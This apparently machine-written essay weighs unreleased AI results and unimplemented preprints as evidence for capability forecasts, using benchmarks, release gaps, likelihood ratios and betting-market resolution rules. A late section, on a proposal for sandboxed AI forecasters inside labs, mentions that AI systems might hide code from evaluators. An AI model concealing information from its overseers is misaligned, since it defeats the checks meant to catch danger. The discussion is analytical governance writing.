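# Unreleased AI research and unimplemented preprints as evidence for capability forecasts

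## What a capability forecast can use as evidence

A capability forecast is a dated probability that some AI system will be able to do a stated task, for instance "a 60% chance that by the end of next year an AI system will solve half of these mathematics problems". Governments, investors and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The evidence behind them varies greatly in quality. If the public can use a system, a forecaster can give it the problems and count how many it solves. But a company may also report a result from an unreleased system, one that its developer has built but the public cannot use. And a research paper may propose a method that would matter a lot in a large model but that, so far as outsiders know, nobody has built into one. Both are evidence, but it is much less clear how far either should change the 60% estimate.

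A survey by the AI Digest gives an idea of what forecasts look like in practice. It asked people how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and 421 answered, most of them early-career AI people who expected fast progress. Five questions concerned benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one AI system with another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later set the median forecasts beside the outcomes:

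| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Updated after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
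| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, months before the public could use it, and the score OpenAI reported raised the FrontierMath starting point in the "updated" column from 2% to 24%. That one developer's statement accounts for more than half of the total rise to 40.7%. The AI Digest updated its reference scores some weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents still reasoned from the old SWE-bench score of 55%.

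### The usual inputs

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes the main ways people forecast advanced AI. One is to ask experts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median date for full automation of labour was 2116, so the wording of the question affects the forecast at least as much as recent news about AI. Another is to use crowd forecasting platforms, which pool many people's guesses and score them afterwards.

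Other forecasters start from computing power. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers on a large body of data, and its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Larger training runs have improved models fairly predictably so far, which makes it tempting to extrapolate. Sarma and colleagues also count company investment as an indirect signal, but caution that the firms that spend the most also often make the boldest predictions.

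Benchmark trends are the most direct evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale and extrapolates the trend among models that were the best at their release. That frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper acknowledges that the extrapolation doesn't account for what drives the trend. Progress could slow if growth in computing power slowed, or accelerate if AI systems sped up AI research.

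A new paper may describe a technique that will change the trend, and a developer's announcement may show that the trend has already changed. Sarma and colleagues note that efficiency gains are hard to forecast, especially when they come from techniques that companies keep secret.

The trends, like the announcements, are open to doubt. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a benchmark score depends on the model, the version of the test, how the tester prompts the model, how much computing the model may use to answer, and who or what marks the answers. Costa's preprint audits the public record for 62 selected systems. Estimates of training compute are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a measured "time horizon" (the length of task, in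 human working time, that a model completes half the time), so a plot of capability against compute from this record would have only seven points.

### Five grades of evidence

Most new methods reach forecasters as preprints, which are research papers made public before, or without, peer review. The main server for computing papers checks that a submission is on topic and has some scholarly value, but referees do not review the results. A preprint can therefore contain anything from a sketch to a careful set of experiments, so it helps to sort the evidence by what someone has built.

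1. **A method that its authors have only described.** In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design meant to learn abstract representations of the world from observation instead of predicting the next word. As it stood in that paper, it was an argument about what would work.
2. **A method that its authors have tested on small models.** The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underneath today's language models, trained all its models on one machine with eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), as Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, records.
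3. **A method that other people have reproduced.** Edward Raff tried to rewrite the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Each one he got to work moved up to this grade.
4. **A result from an unreleased system.** The o3 score on FrontierMath was one in December 2024.
5. **A system that the public can use.** Meta published the weights of Llama 3, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and test it.

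The order is not strict. In a forecast about FrontierMath, a method in grade three may have a well-confirmed effect, such as a lower error rate in small models across several laboratories, and still leave open whether any system built with it could solve a single FrontierMath problem. OpenAI's announcement in grade four reported an o3 score on that benchmark. A reader who thought the announcement was probably honest and the score competently measured had much better evidence of capability from it than from the reproduced method. The method is easier to check, because a university group can rerun the small experiment but could do almost nothing with the o3 score except decide whether to believe it.

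Evidence within a grade also varies a lot. Experiments on large models are very expensive, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the natural remedy as experimenting on small models and applying the findings to large ones. The paper reports that the cost of research on training large models has instead grown exponentially, and it quotes the complaint that small-scale findings often fail to carry over. One reason it gives is that small models are unusually hard to tune, so the effect of poor settings can be mistaken for a property of the method. Small tests can also hide a real benefit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studies Canon layers, a small addition to a model that passes information between neighbouring words. At what it calls academic scale, 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, the differences between designs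 nearly vanished. At 8 billion parameters, the layers reduced the training text Transformers needed by about 30%. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller runs might have dropped the idea. Both sets of runs belong in grade two because the authors did the testing themselves, but the larger runs are much better evidence about large models.

### What "unimplemented" leaves open

For forecasting, a preprint is unimplemented if nobody is known to have built its method into a system of the scale the forecast concerns, even if its authors tested the method on small models. To most people, "unimplemented" suggests that no working code exists, which is false for most machine-learning papers.

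Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. They counted 92% as empirical, which generally means that the authors ran something. Whether they let others have the code is a separate matter, and the answer depends heavily on how one counts:

- Coakley and colleagues found that 69% of empirical papers documented open code in 2024, up from 13% in 2014.
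- Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked for public training or testing code at a partly different set of conferences. They put the share at 40–50% depending on the venue, with a marked drop in 2025.
- *Paper2Code* (2025) counted only papers with a link to the code-hosting site GitHub in the abstract, and got 19.5% for three conferences in 2024.

The last figure surely underestimates how much code is shared, because many papers put the link elsewhere. All three figures cover accepted conference papers. Many of those began as preprints, but preprints that never passed review may well do worse.

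So the code usually exists, but the experiments are usually small. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Only 13.3% dealt with pretraining, the first and usually most expensive phase, in which a model learns from bulk data. These numbers are uncertain because only about one paper in six stated its GPU count. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper indicated. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language processing, where 11.7% of the 2025 papers that stated a GPU count used nine or more.

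Even tenfold underreporting would not close the gap. Barnett's figures imply that training a frontier model in 2025 took between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations. All the experiments in the Transformer paper together took about $4 \times 10^{19}$, which is 250,000 to 2.5 million times less. Even the 8-billion-parameter model in *Physics of Language Models* used about a fifteenth of the training compute (model size times amount of training text) of Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small model.

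Small experiments still have some value as evidence. Barnett catalogued 36 methods used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and about half of them needed no more computing in their original papers than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. That list contains only methods that succeeded, though, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how often methods that work at small scale are later adopted. Many conditions must be met before a paper leads to a capability, and a working small model meets only the first few.

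The definition includes the words "nobody is known to have" because a method that looks unimplemented from outside may already be running inside a commercial product. According to *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), recent frontier releases reveal very little about design or training, and even parameter counts are often only rumoured. Barnett had to use open models because their developers explain how they built them.

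### Three things an announcement can be evidence for

Forecasters sometimes argue about whether an announcement counts when they have different claims in mind. It helps to distinguish at least three: that a capability exists somewhere, that the public can use it, and that a particular method produced it.

Sarma and colleagues make the first part of this distinction by defining "capability existence" as the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. They treat deployment in widely used products as a later stage, which a company may delay for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. The o3 announcement was good evidence of existence, if one trusted it. It was weaker evidence about when the public would get the same performance, and it gave outsiders little evidence about which technique was responsible.

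The Canon layers paper provides nearly the opposite kind of evidence. Its experiments compare models with and without the layers, so they are decent evidence that the layers cause the saving. They don't show that any system can do a task no system could do before. Llama 3 provides some evidence on all three questions, because Meta released the weights and described the training in detail. However, a description of the whole training process doesn't show how much each part contributed.

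A forecaster with a sound view of the technology can still get a forecast wrong by mixing up the targets. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Epoch AI found from respondents' stated reasons that many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test for fear of scrutiny. Those respondents were forecasting disclosure as much as capability. The RE-Bench outcome has a related problem. The 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that newer models nobody had tested might have scored higher. A question's target depends on its resolution rule, the written rule that decides when the question has come true.

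### Likelihood ratios

How strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim can be put as a number, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. It multiplies the odds of the claim:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

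Suppose a neighbour's light is on 80% of evenings when she is home and 20% of evenings when she is away, because she sometimes forgets to switch it off. Seeing the light on then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, in favour of her being home. Someone who thought she was equally likely to be in or out (odds of 1 to 1) should now put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Someone who knew she had planned a trip, and started at 1 to 9, should apply the same ratio and move to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If she has put the lamp on a timer that runs every evening, the ratio is 1 and seeing the light on gives no evidence about whether she is home.

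Likewise, a developer's impressive claim is weak evidence if the company would have been about as likely to make it had it been false. The likelihood ratio of an announcement also depends on which claim it is used to support. The o3 result might deserve a high ratio for the claim that some system can now solve a quarter of these problems. But the ratio would be close to 1 for the claim that a certain published method made this possible, since OpenAI would presumably have announced the same score whatever had produced it.

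A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given whether the claim is true. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audited record came from a single measurement programme, run by the evaluation organisation METR. Those results share tasks and scoring methods, so an error in either could affect all 52. A forecaster who multiplied their ratios as if they were independent would be far too confident.

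## Whether unreleased research should count

The simplest way to handle unreleased research is to leave it out. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. If other people are going to rely on a forecast, they must be able to check its evidence.
2. Nobody outside a developer can check its unreleased research.

It follows that unreleased research should not count. A forecaster who followed this rule in January 2025 would have put the best FrontierMath score at 2%, ignoring the score of just over 25% that OpenAI had already reported for o3. But the rule would also protect the forecaster from companies' exaggerations and honest mistakes, which are equally hard to detect from outside.

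### Does evidence have to be checkable?

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific statement is objective if other people can test it. Gualtiero Piccinini gave a practical reason for requiring this in *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods* (2003). If two investigators each use a method that nobody else can use, they may reach opposite answers to the same question, and nobody can find out who is right. Forecasters who relied on private tips from different AI companies could easily have the same problem.

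Alvin Goldman objected in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997) that working science doesn't meet the demand that evidence be public. Psychologists who study consciousness rely on people's reports of their own experience, which no experimenter can inspect. Piccinini answers that the reports themselves are public, since anyone can record what a subject said and argue about what best explains it.

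Announcements work similarly. Outsiders could not rerun OpenAI's test in December 2024, but they all knew that OpenAI had reported the score, and they could ask how likely the company was to report it if it was false. The answer affects the likelihood ratio, and outsiders can at least debate it publicly. So a forecaster who accepts that evidence must be public can still use the announcement, but can't treat the score as independently measured.

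Published science depends on trust as well. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig used the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked the whole experiment alone. Philosophers disagree about when people may believe what others tell them. David Hume thought a hearer needs past experience of how often such reports are true, while Thomas Reid thought people may trust by default until they have a reason for doubt. For AI announcements the two views have nearly the same implication, because a company's hope of selling the system it describes is already a reason for doubt. Either way, a forecaster has to check how often the developer's earlier claims proved true.

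### Can outsiders check unreleased research?

Outsiders often can't verify what unreleased models can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced ones may be especially difficult to assess. The paper also distinguishes whether a model is unreleased from whether its developer uses it internally for what the paper calls privileged tasks, such as AI research or generating training data. Forecasters tend to confuse the two, but a developer can use a public model for privileged tasks too. Outsiders can then test the model but can't see how much of the company's research it does. A forecast about automated AI research needs to account for both the model's capabilities and how much of the research it does.

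Outsiders can sometimes check claims about unreleased models, at least in part. A mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Developers also sometimes give outside evaluators early access. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a post from late June 2026, notes that METR has publicly stated that OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. Many unreleased systems also become public within months, so claims that nobody can check now can often be tested later.

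Outsiders can usually rerun the small experiments in an unimplemented preprint. But the forecast depends on the claim that the method would work at frontier scale, and checking that means paying for a very large training run. If forecasters excluded every claim that outsiders can't afford to check, they would have to drop all predictions about larger models, including the compute trends that many forecasters start from.

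### The requirement of total evidence

Rudolf Carnap gave the classic argument against leaving evidence out in *On the Application of Inductive Logic* (1947). He held that anyone who applies probabilities to a real decision must base them on all the evidence they have, because different parts of it can support very different probabilities. A forecaster who may choose which parts to use can therefore get almost any answer. In January 2025, a forecaster who considered only public systems would have had reason to expect slow progress on FrontierMath, while one who also considered the o3 announcement would have had reason to expect fast progress.

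I. J. Good later showed, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), why someone who cares only about results should agree. Suppose a person can choose between several actions $a$ with uncertain payoffs $U_a$, and can look at some free evidence $e$ first. Then

$$E\big[\max_a E(U_a \mid e)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E(U_a)$$

The left side is the average payoff of looking at the evidence and then picking the best action, and the right side is the payoff of picking without looking. Looking can't do worse on average, because a person who has looked can still pick the action they would have picked without looking.

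In a made-up example, a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer has a system with some capability. If the developer has one, there is a 60% chance that it will announce it by June. If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance of an announcement, because companies exaggerate and make mistakes. The forecaster's probability that the system exists should rise to 67% after an announcement and fall to 25% if there is none by June. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Updating in this way, rather than staying at 40%, lowers the forecaster's expected score from 0.24 to 0.20.

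However, Good's result relies on the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the developer is just as likely to make the announcement whether or not the system exists (36% either way), but the forecaster still believes the 60% and 20%. The expected score is then 0.28, so this forecaster loses as much by trusting the announcement as the better-informed one gained. This seems to me the best case for exclusion, which is a crude safeguard for people who can't tell good announcements from bad. But a forecaster who knows about this weakness can use a smaller likelihood ratio. Exclusion amounts to setting the ratio at exactly 1, which needs to be justified just as any other value would.

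Carnap's requirement of total evidence covers only what a forecaster knows, so someone who has never heard of a particular internal model doesn't violate it by leaving that model out. But every forecaster knows that developers have systems the public hasn't seen, and that fact is part of the total evidence too.

### How late the public record runs

The argument for counting unreleased research is that forecasts lag behind actual progress without it. A forecaster who looks only at public systems dates every advance to its release and misses what developers have built but not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies may use their best internal systems to speed up AI research, which could affect what systems they release later, and when.

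The delay between internal development and public release matters more for some forecasts than others. Forecasts of when a capability will first exist anywhere will be late by roughly that delay if they rely on public release dates. When forecasting public access, past release dates already include the usual delay, so it causes errors only if it changes.

Several people have tried to estimate the gap. Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives dates for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic used internally before announcing it publicly. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, quotes an estimate for xAI's Grok 3. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, gives the date Anthropic first used Mythos internally. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*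 (Hari, 2026) gives the date the public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5.

| System | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Known inside OpenAI as "Q*" by November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Grok 3 | End of pretraining | Public release, 2025 | About 1 month |
| Claude Mythos | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Published test results | About 1 month |
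| Claude Mythos | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | First public model of its class, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |

These intervals start and end at different points, so averaging them would be misleading. A model also isn't finished when pretraining ends, and GPT-4 probably improved during the seven months before its release. Still, the gap seems to have shrunk by early 2025 and grown again in 2026.

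Shlegeris, who wrote before Anthropic had released any Mythos-class model to the public, attributed the shrinking gap to competition, which no longer allowed OpenAI to hold back a leading model for seven months. His median guess was that a job inside a frontier company would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This estimate covers all kinds of information, and he already hears a lot of industry gossip, so the figure for an ordinary forecaster should be higher. He expected the gap to keep shrinking in the short term, and to grow again if one company got so far ahead that it faced little pressure to release.

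Safety concerns and government intervention widened the gap first. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, US export controls on Fable, and government restrictions on GPT-5.6. Hari reports that a federal directive took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, three days after its release, and that Anthropic restored it on 1 July. *Model access for third-parties*, written while Fable 5 was offline, says the public could not buy access to the most powerful models at any price. It says public models would probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months, whereas earlier lags of a few weeks had hardly mattered.

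By September the evidence was less clear. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 for paying customers on the same day as Mythos 5.1, and described the two as the same underlying model with extra safeguards on Fable. That removed most of the delay between announcement and public use, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic had already been using the model.

AI researchers disagree about whether companies will release models capable of AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed the question. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected companies to release them. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models trained on its output. In that case the public would never get the strongest system, so the gap between internal and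 public models couldn't be measured as a delay in months. Others pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting.

The difference in capability can grow even if the delay stays constant. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed at first that AI time horizons double every 4.5 months. At that rate, a system three to six months ahead has a time horizon 1.6 to 2.5 times as long. If doublings came faster, the same lead in months would produce a larger ratio.

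Academic research lags by more than this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, finds that the median paper tested a model about 10 points behind the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model capability. At the audit's estimated frontier growth of about 12.5 points a year, 10 points is nearly ten months of progress. This conversion is rough. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, and at that pace 10 points would be five months. By either estimate, a forecaster who relied only on published academic evaluations would probably be further out of date than one who used every public system but ignored unreleased ones.

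### The argument that AI 2027 dropped

The AI 2027 team made an easily repeated mistake about the gap between internal and public systems. Its timelines model extrapolated METR's time-horizon data, and the results depended heavily on whether growth was exponential (with a constant doubling time) or faster. One of the team's reasons for expecting faster growth was that the gap had shrunk from seven months for GPT-4 to about one for Grok 3. The team argued that accounting for this would tilt the trend further towards faster-than-exponential growth.

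titotal pointed out that the correction goes the other way. METR's data uses public release dates. To recover the dates when developers finished their models, one has to subtract the gap from each release date, and the early models move back further than the recent ones:

$$\text{time between completions} = \text{time between releases} + (\text{early gap} - \text{late gap})$$

Suppose two models were released 24 months apart, and the time horizon doubled four times between them. Going by release dates, it doubled every six months. But if developers finished the first model seven months before its release and the second model one month before, they finished the two 30 months apart, and the time horizon doubled every 7.5 months. The shrinking gap between completion and release made progress look faster than it was. Its effect on the curve's shape is less certain. If the gap shrinks steadily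 over the whole period, only the slope changes, but if it shrinks late, progress can appear to have sped up recently. titotal also doubted the adjustment itself, because METR tested the models as released, and they might have scored lower when pretraining ended.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument. This changed the forecast little because the argument had been one consideration among several. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that titotal's corrections delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months, and attributes the delay to fixing a bug elsewhere in the model. All the corrections and improvements together, including another critic's, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029.

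The team still counted internal systems. Its forecast was always about when the leading company would develop a superhuman coder internally. But it stopped inferring a faster trend from a change in the gap between internal development and release. By the same arithmetic, when that gap widens, as it did in spring 2026, release dates understate the pace of progress inside companies.

### Updating, persuading and resolving

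Much of the disagreement about excluding unreleased research goes away once people specify what they want the evidence for. For example, an Anthropic employee who had used Mythos by early March 2026 would have been foolish to ignore what she had seen if she was forecasting AI progress for her own purposes, since Carnap's requirement to use all available evidence applies to her in full.

She would have found it much harder to persuade anyone else. She couldn't show outsiders the model, and she probably couldn't tell them about it without breaking an agreement with her employer. Anyone who believed her would have been relying on her honesty and judgement, and someone with no reason to trust her could reasonably have kept their existing view.

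Her experience also could not have settled a bet, because people who bet against each other need a rule that both sides can apply to the same facts, or the loser will dispute the result. Betting markets may also try to keep such evidence from affecting prices. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, had a market on the release of Mythos. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* reproduces the market's terms, which bar anyone with material non-public information from trading.

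The case for requiring checkable evidence is therefore strongest when resolving forecasting questions and weakest when updating one's own beliefs. Publishing a forecast falls in between, and forecasters can help readers by giving two probabilities. A forecaster who writes "35% from public systems alone, 50% including the score the developer reported" has given the report a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Readers who think the developer is less honest than the forecaster does can substitute their own ratio and keep the rest of the forecast.

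### What resolution rules accept

Existing questions treat unreleased systems very differently. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and a mathematics exam. Under its early wording, the developers can either demonstrate this directly or make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can pass. The question resolves to the day a talk, press release, paper or other report first describes the system to the public, even if nobody outside the company can use it. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also emphasizes disclosure, as the title specifies a system "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Metaculus has a harder question about general AI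 with the same phrase in its title, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that harder question for its own traders.

Markets on product releases require public access. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* counts an open beta or an open waiting list but not a closed beta "or any form of private access". Other rules count an unreleased model only if the developer withheld it for a particular reason. One draft rule, for a market on whether companies would keep AI coding tools to themselves, excluded models that a company held back for safety or was still training, but counted a model that was ready for release if the company kept it to monopolise commercial software. Outsiders would have trouble applying that rule because they would have to know why the company was withholding the model.

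Mythos shows how far apart these rules can be. Here are four questions about it, with the date on which each came true:

| Question | Date |
|---|---|
| Is a developer using such a system internally? | 24 February 2026 |
| Has the public learned of the system, with the developer's confirmation? | 26 March 2026 |
| Can the public use a Mythos-class model? | 9 June 2026 |
| Can the public use a model called Mythos? | Not by early September 2026 |

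The March date is the date of a leak, after which Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. A strict judge might wait for the published test results before deciding that Anthropic had described the model's capabilities. The June date depends on counting Fable 5 as a model of the same class, as Polymarket does in a later market about the next model of that class. In its original Mythos market, Polymarket counts a model with a different name only if Anthropic or credible reporting confirms that it is the model in the leak.

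Two people who agreed completely about Anthropic's progress could still have given very different probabilities for "Mythos by the end of April" if one meant the announcement and the other meant public access, which came 75 days later.

The same thing happened with real money on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Hari compares two Kalshi markets. The first, on when Anthropic would release its next Mythos-class model under either name, paid out that afternoon because customers could buy Fable 5.1. The second, on when Anthropic would release a model called Mythos to the public, stayed open because only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1. After the announcement, traders offered 15 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if a public Mythos came out before 2027, and sellers wanted 24. Those prices measured opinion about Anthropic's naming and access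 policy at least as much as about AI progress.

Sometimes the conditions of a test cause the dispute. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader argued that a new model could earn the gold on the most recent Olympiad's problems if it hadn't seen them, because that would show the technical capability existed. But the market's conditions also included requirements to be met before the competition, and the trader accepted that a strict reading would keep the market open.

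More detailed records would make such questions easier to write. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes tracking four dates for every model: when the developer announced it, when people could use it online, when they could download its weights, and when a given kind of user could run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered it online the same day, and released the weights eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so most people who could download it can't yet run it. Forecasts about internal systems would also need the date internal use began, which usually only the developer knows.

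### Giving forecasters inside information

Developers could give some forecasters access to unreleased systems, which forecasters otherwise can't see. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR asked developers to test models before widespread internal use, to forecast what their future models could do, and to disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they hadn't released. METR accepted that developers need not share everything, since secrecy gives some protection against theft.

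According to Shlegeris, California's SB 53 requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. This gives the state some information, but forecasters may not get any. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that an unclear line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let companies keep systems they already use internally outside such rules.

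*Model access for third-parties* proposes that outside groups get the same models as company staff. The candidates include organisations that track and forecast AI capabilities, such as Epoch AI and METR. The post is mainly about letting these groups use the models for their own work, but they would also learn how capable the most advanced models are. They might not be free to share what they learn. A commenter who works on METR's evaluation methods expected that, if a model were still unannounced, METR would usually wait for its release before complaining publicly about poor access. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether evaluators should say which models they can use. A forecaster who can't disclose this evidence can still use it to update a forecast, but readers have to trust the forecaster instead of the company. That may still be an improvement, because an independent evaluator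 has less to gain from exaggeration.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests a way to publish the forecast and keep the evidence secret. An outside agency would run several AI forecasting models inside every frontier company, with read-only access to code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specified dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the company carried on as planned. The models would have no outbound network connection, and only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave the company. High probabilities would trigger regulatory action, possibly a pause in development.

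Outsiders could check the system's track record even though they couldn't check the reasons behind these numbers. Abaluck wants it first to beat good human forecasters and prediction markets on questions about frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. By Abaluck's analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). Inside information might make up the difference, though nobody has shown that yet.

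One weakness of the proposal is that a good record on release dates may be weak evidence of accuracy on rare disasters, which give almost no chance to learn from mistakes. Another is that companies facing a pause would have a reason to hide information from the forecasting models. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for concealment, but admits that probably no one could entirely prevent AI systems from hiding code from the evaluators.

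Abaluck would also like companies to run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade with money the company gives them. These markets would draw on the knowledge of the best-informed people, whom public exchanges like Kalshi exclude. Outsiders would benefit only if the company published the prices.

### When the strongest systems stay inside

Access to companies' internal work would also help people judge old forecasts, which is getting harder as the strongest systems stay internal. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, gave this about a 6% chance and tried to make the prediction precise enough to judge. One of its tests was whether AI could do virtually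 all of a company's AI research and development without human help. Company employees should find that fairly easy to judge, but Redwood Research noted that people relying on public evidence could find out late if companies don't release their best systems quickly.

Waiting until after the deadline to decide whether unreleased research counts favours whoever made the bold prediction, because if no public system qualifies, supporters can always suggest that a company has one it hasn't shown. Redwood Research limited this by stating in advance that the prediction will have clearly failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously can't do what was predicted.

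A company's own statement is a poor basis for deciding that a forecast came true. Under a rule like the early Metaculus wording, a credible claim from Anthropic that it had the predicted system could decide whether Anthropic's own prediction came true. A better rule would name an independent judge with access to the system and set a date after which claims about earlier internal systems no longer count.

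## Performance claims for systems outsiders cannot run

Until a developer releases a system, forecasters depend on reports from the developer, its staff and a few invited testers. Some are much better evidence than others. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders later tested the system, or one close to it, which gives some idea of how far to trust each kind of report.

### From unnamed staff to outside tests

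The weakest claim is a remark by an unnamed employee. Readers can't tell what the employee has seen, or whether the reporter mostly heard from people who share one view. Such remarks also rarely include a number that anyone could later compare with test results.

A leaked document is somewhat better because other people can read its exact words. Readers may also trust a leak because the company didn't mean them to see it, but whether they should depends on what the document was for. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic described the Claude Mythos drafts that leaked in March 2026 as early versions of content it was considering for publication. That makes them closer to advertising than to a candid internal memo.

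A developer's own benchmark table can mislead through its choice of comparison, even if every number is correct. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes the test conditions. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh", which is below Astra's maximum. That probably exaggerated the difference in cost, though it may have understated the difference in score. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that Fable led Astra by 65 to 62 on a broader index run by the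 testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Developers can also test many variants and publish the best. A popular benchmark can lose its value as models learn about it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading developers published scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks in 2025. It also warns of new forms of contamination, in which a model scores well because its training covered similar material.

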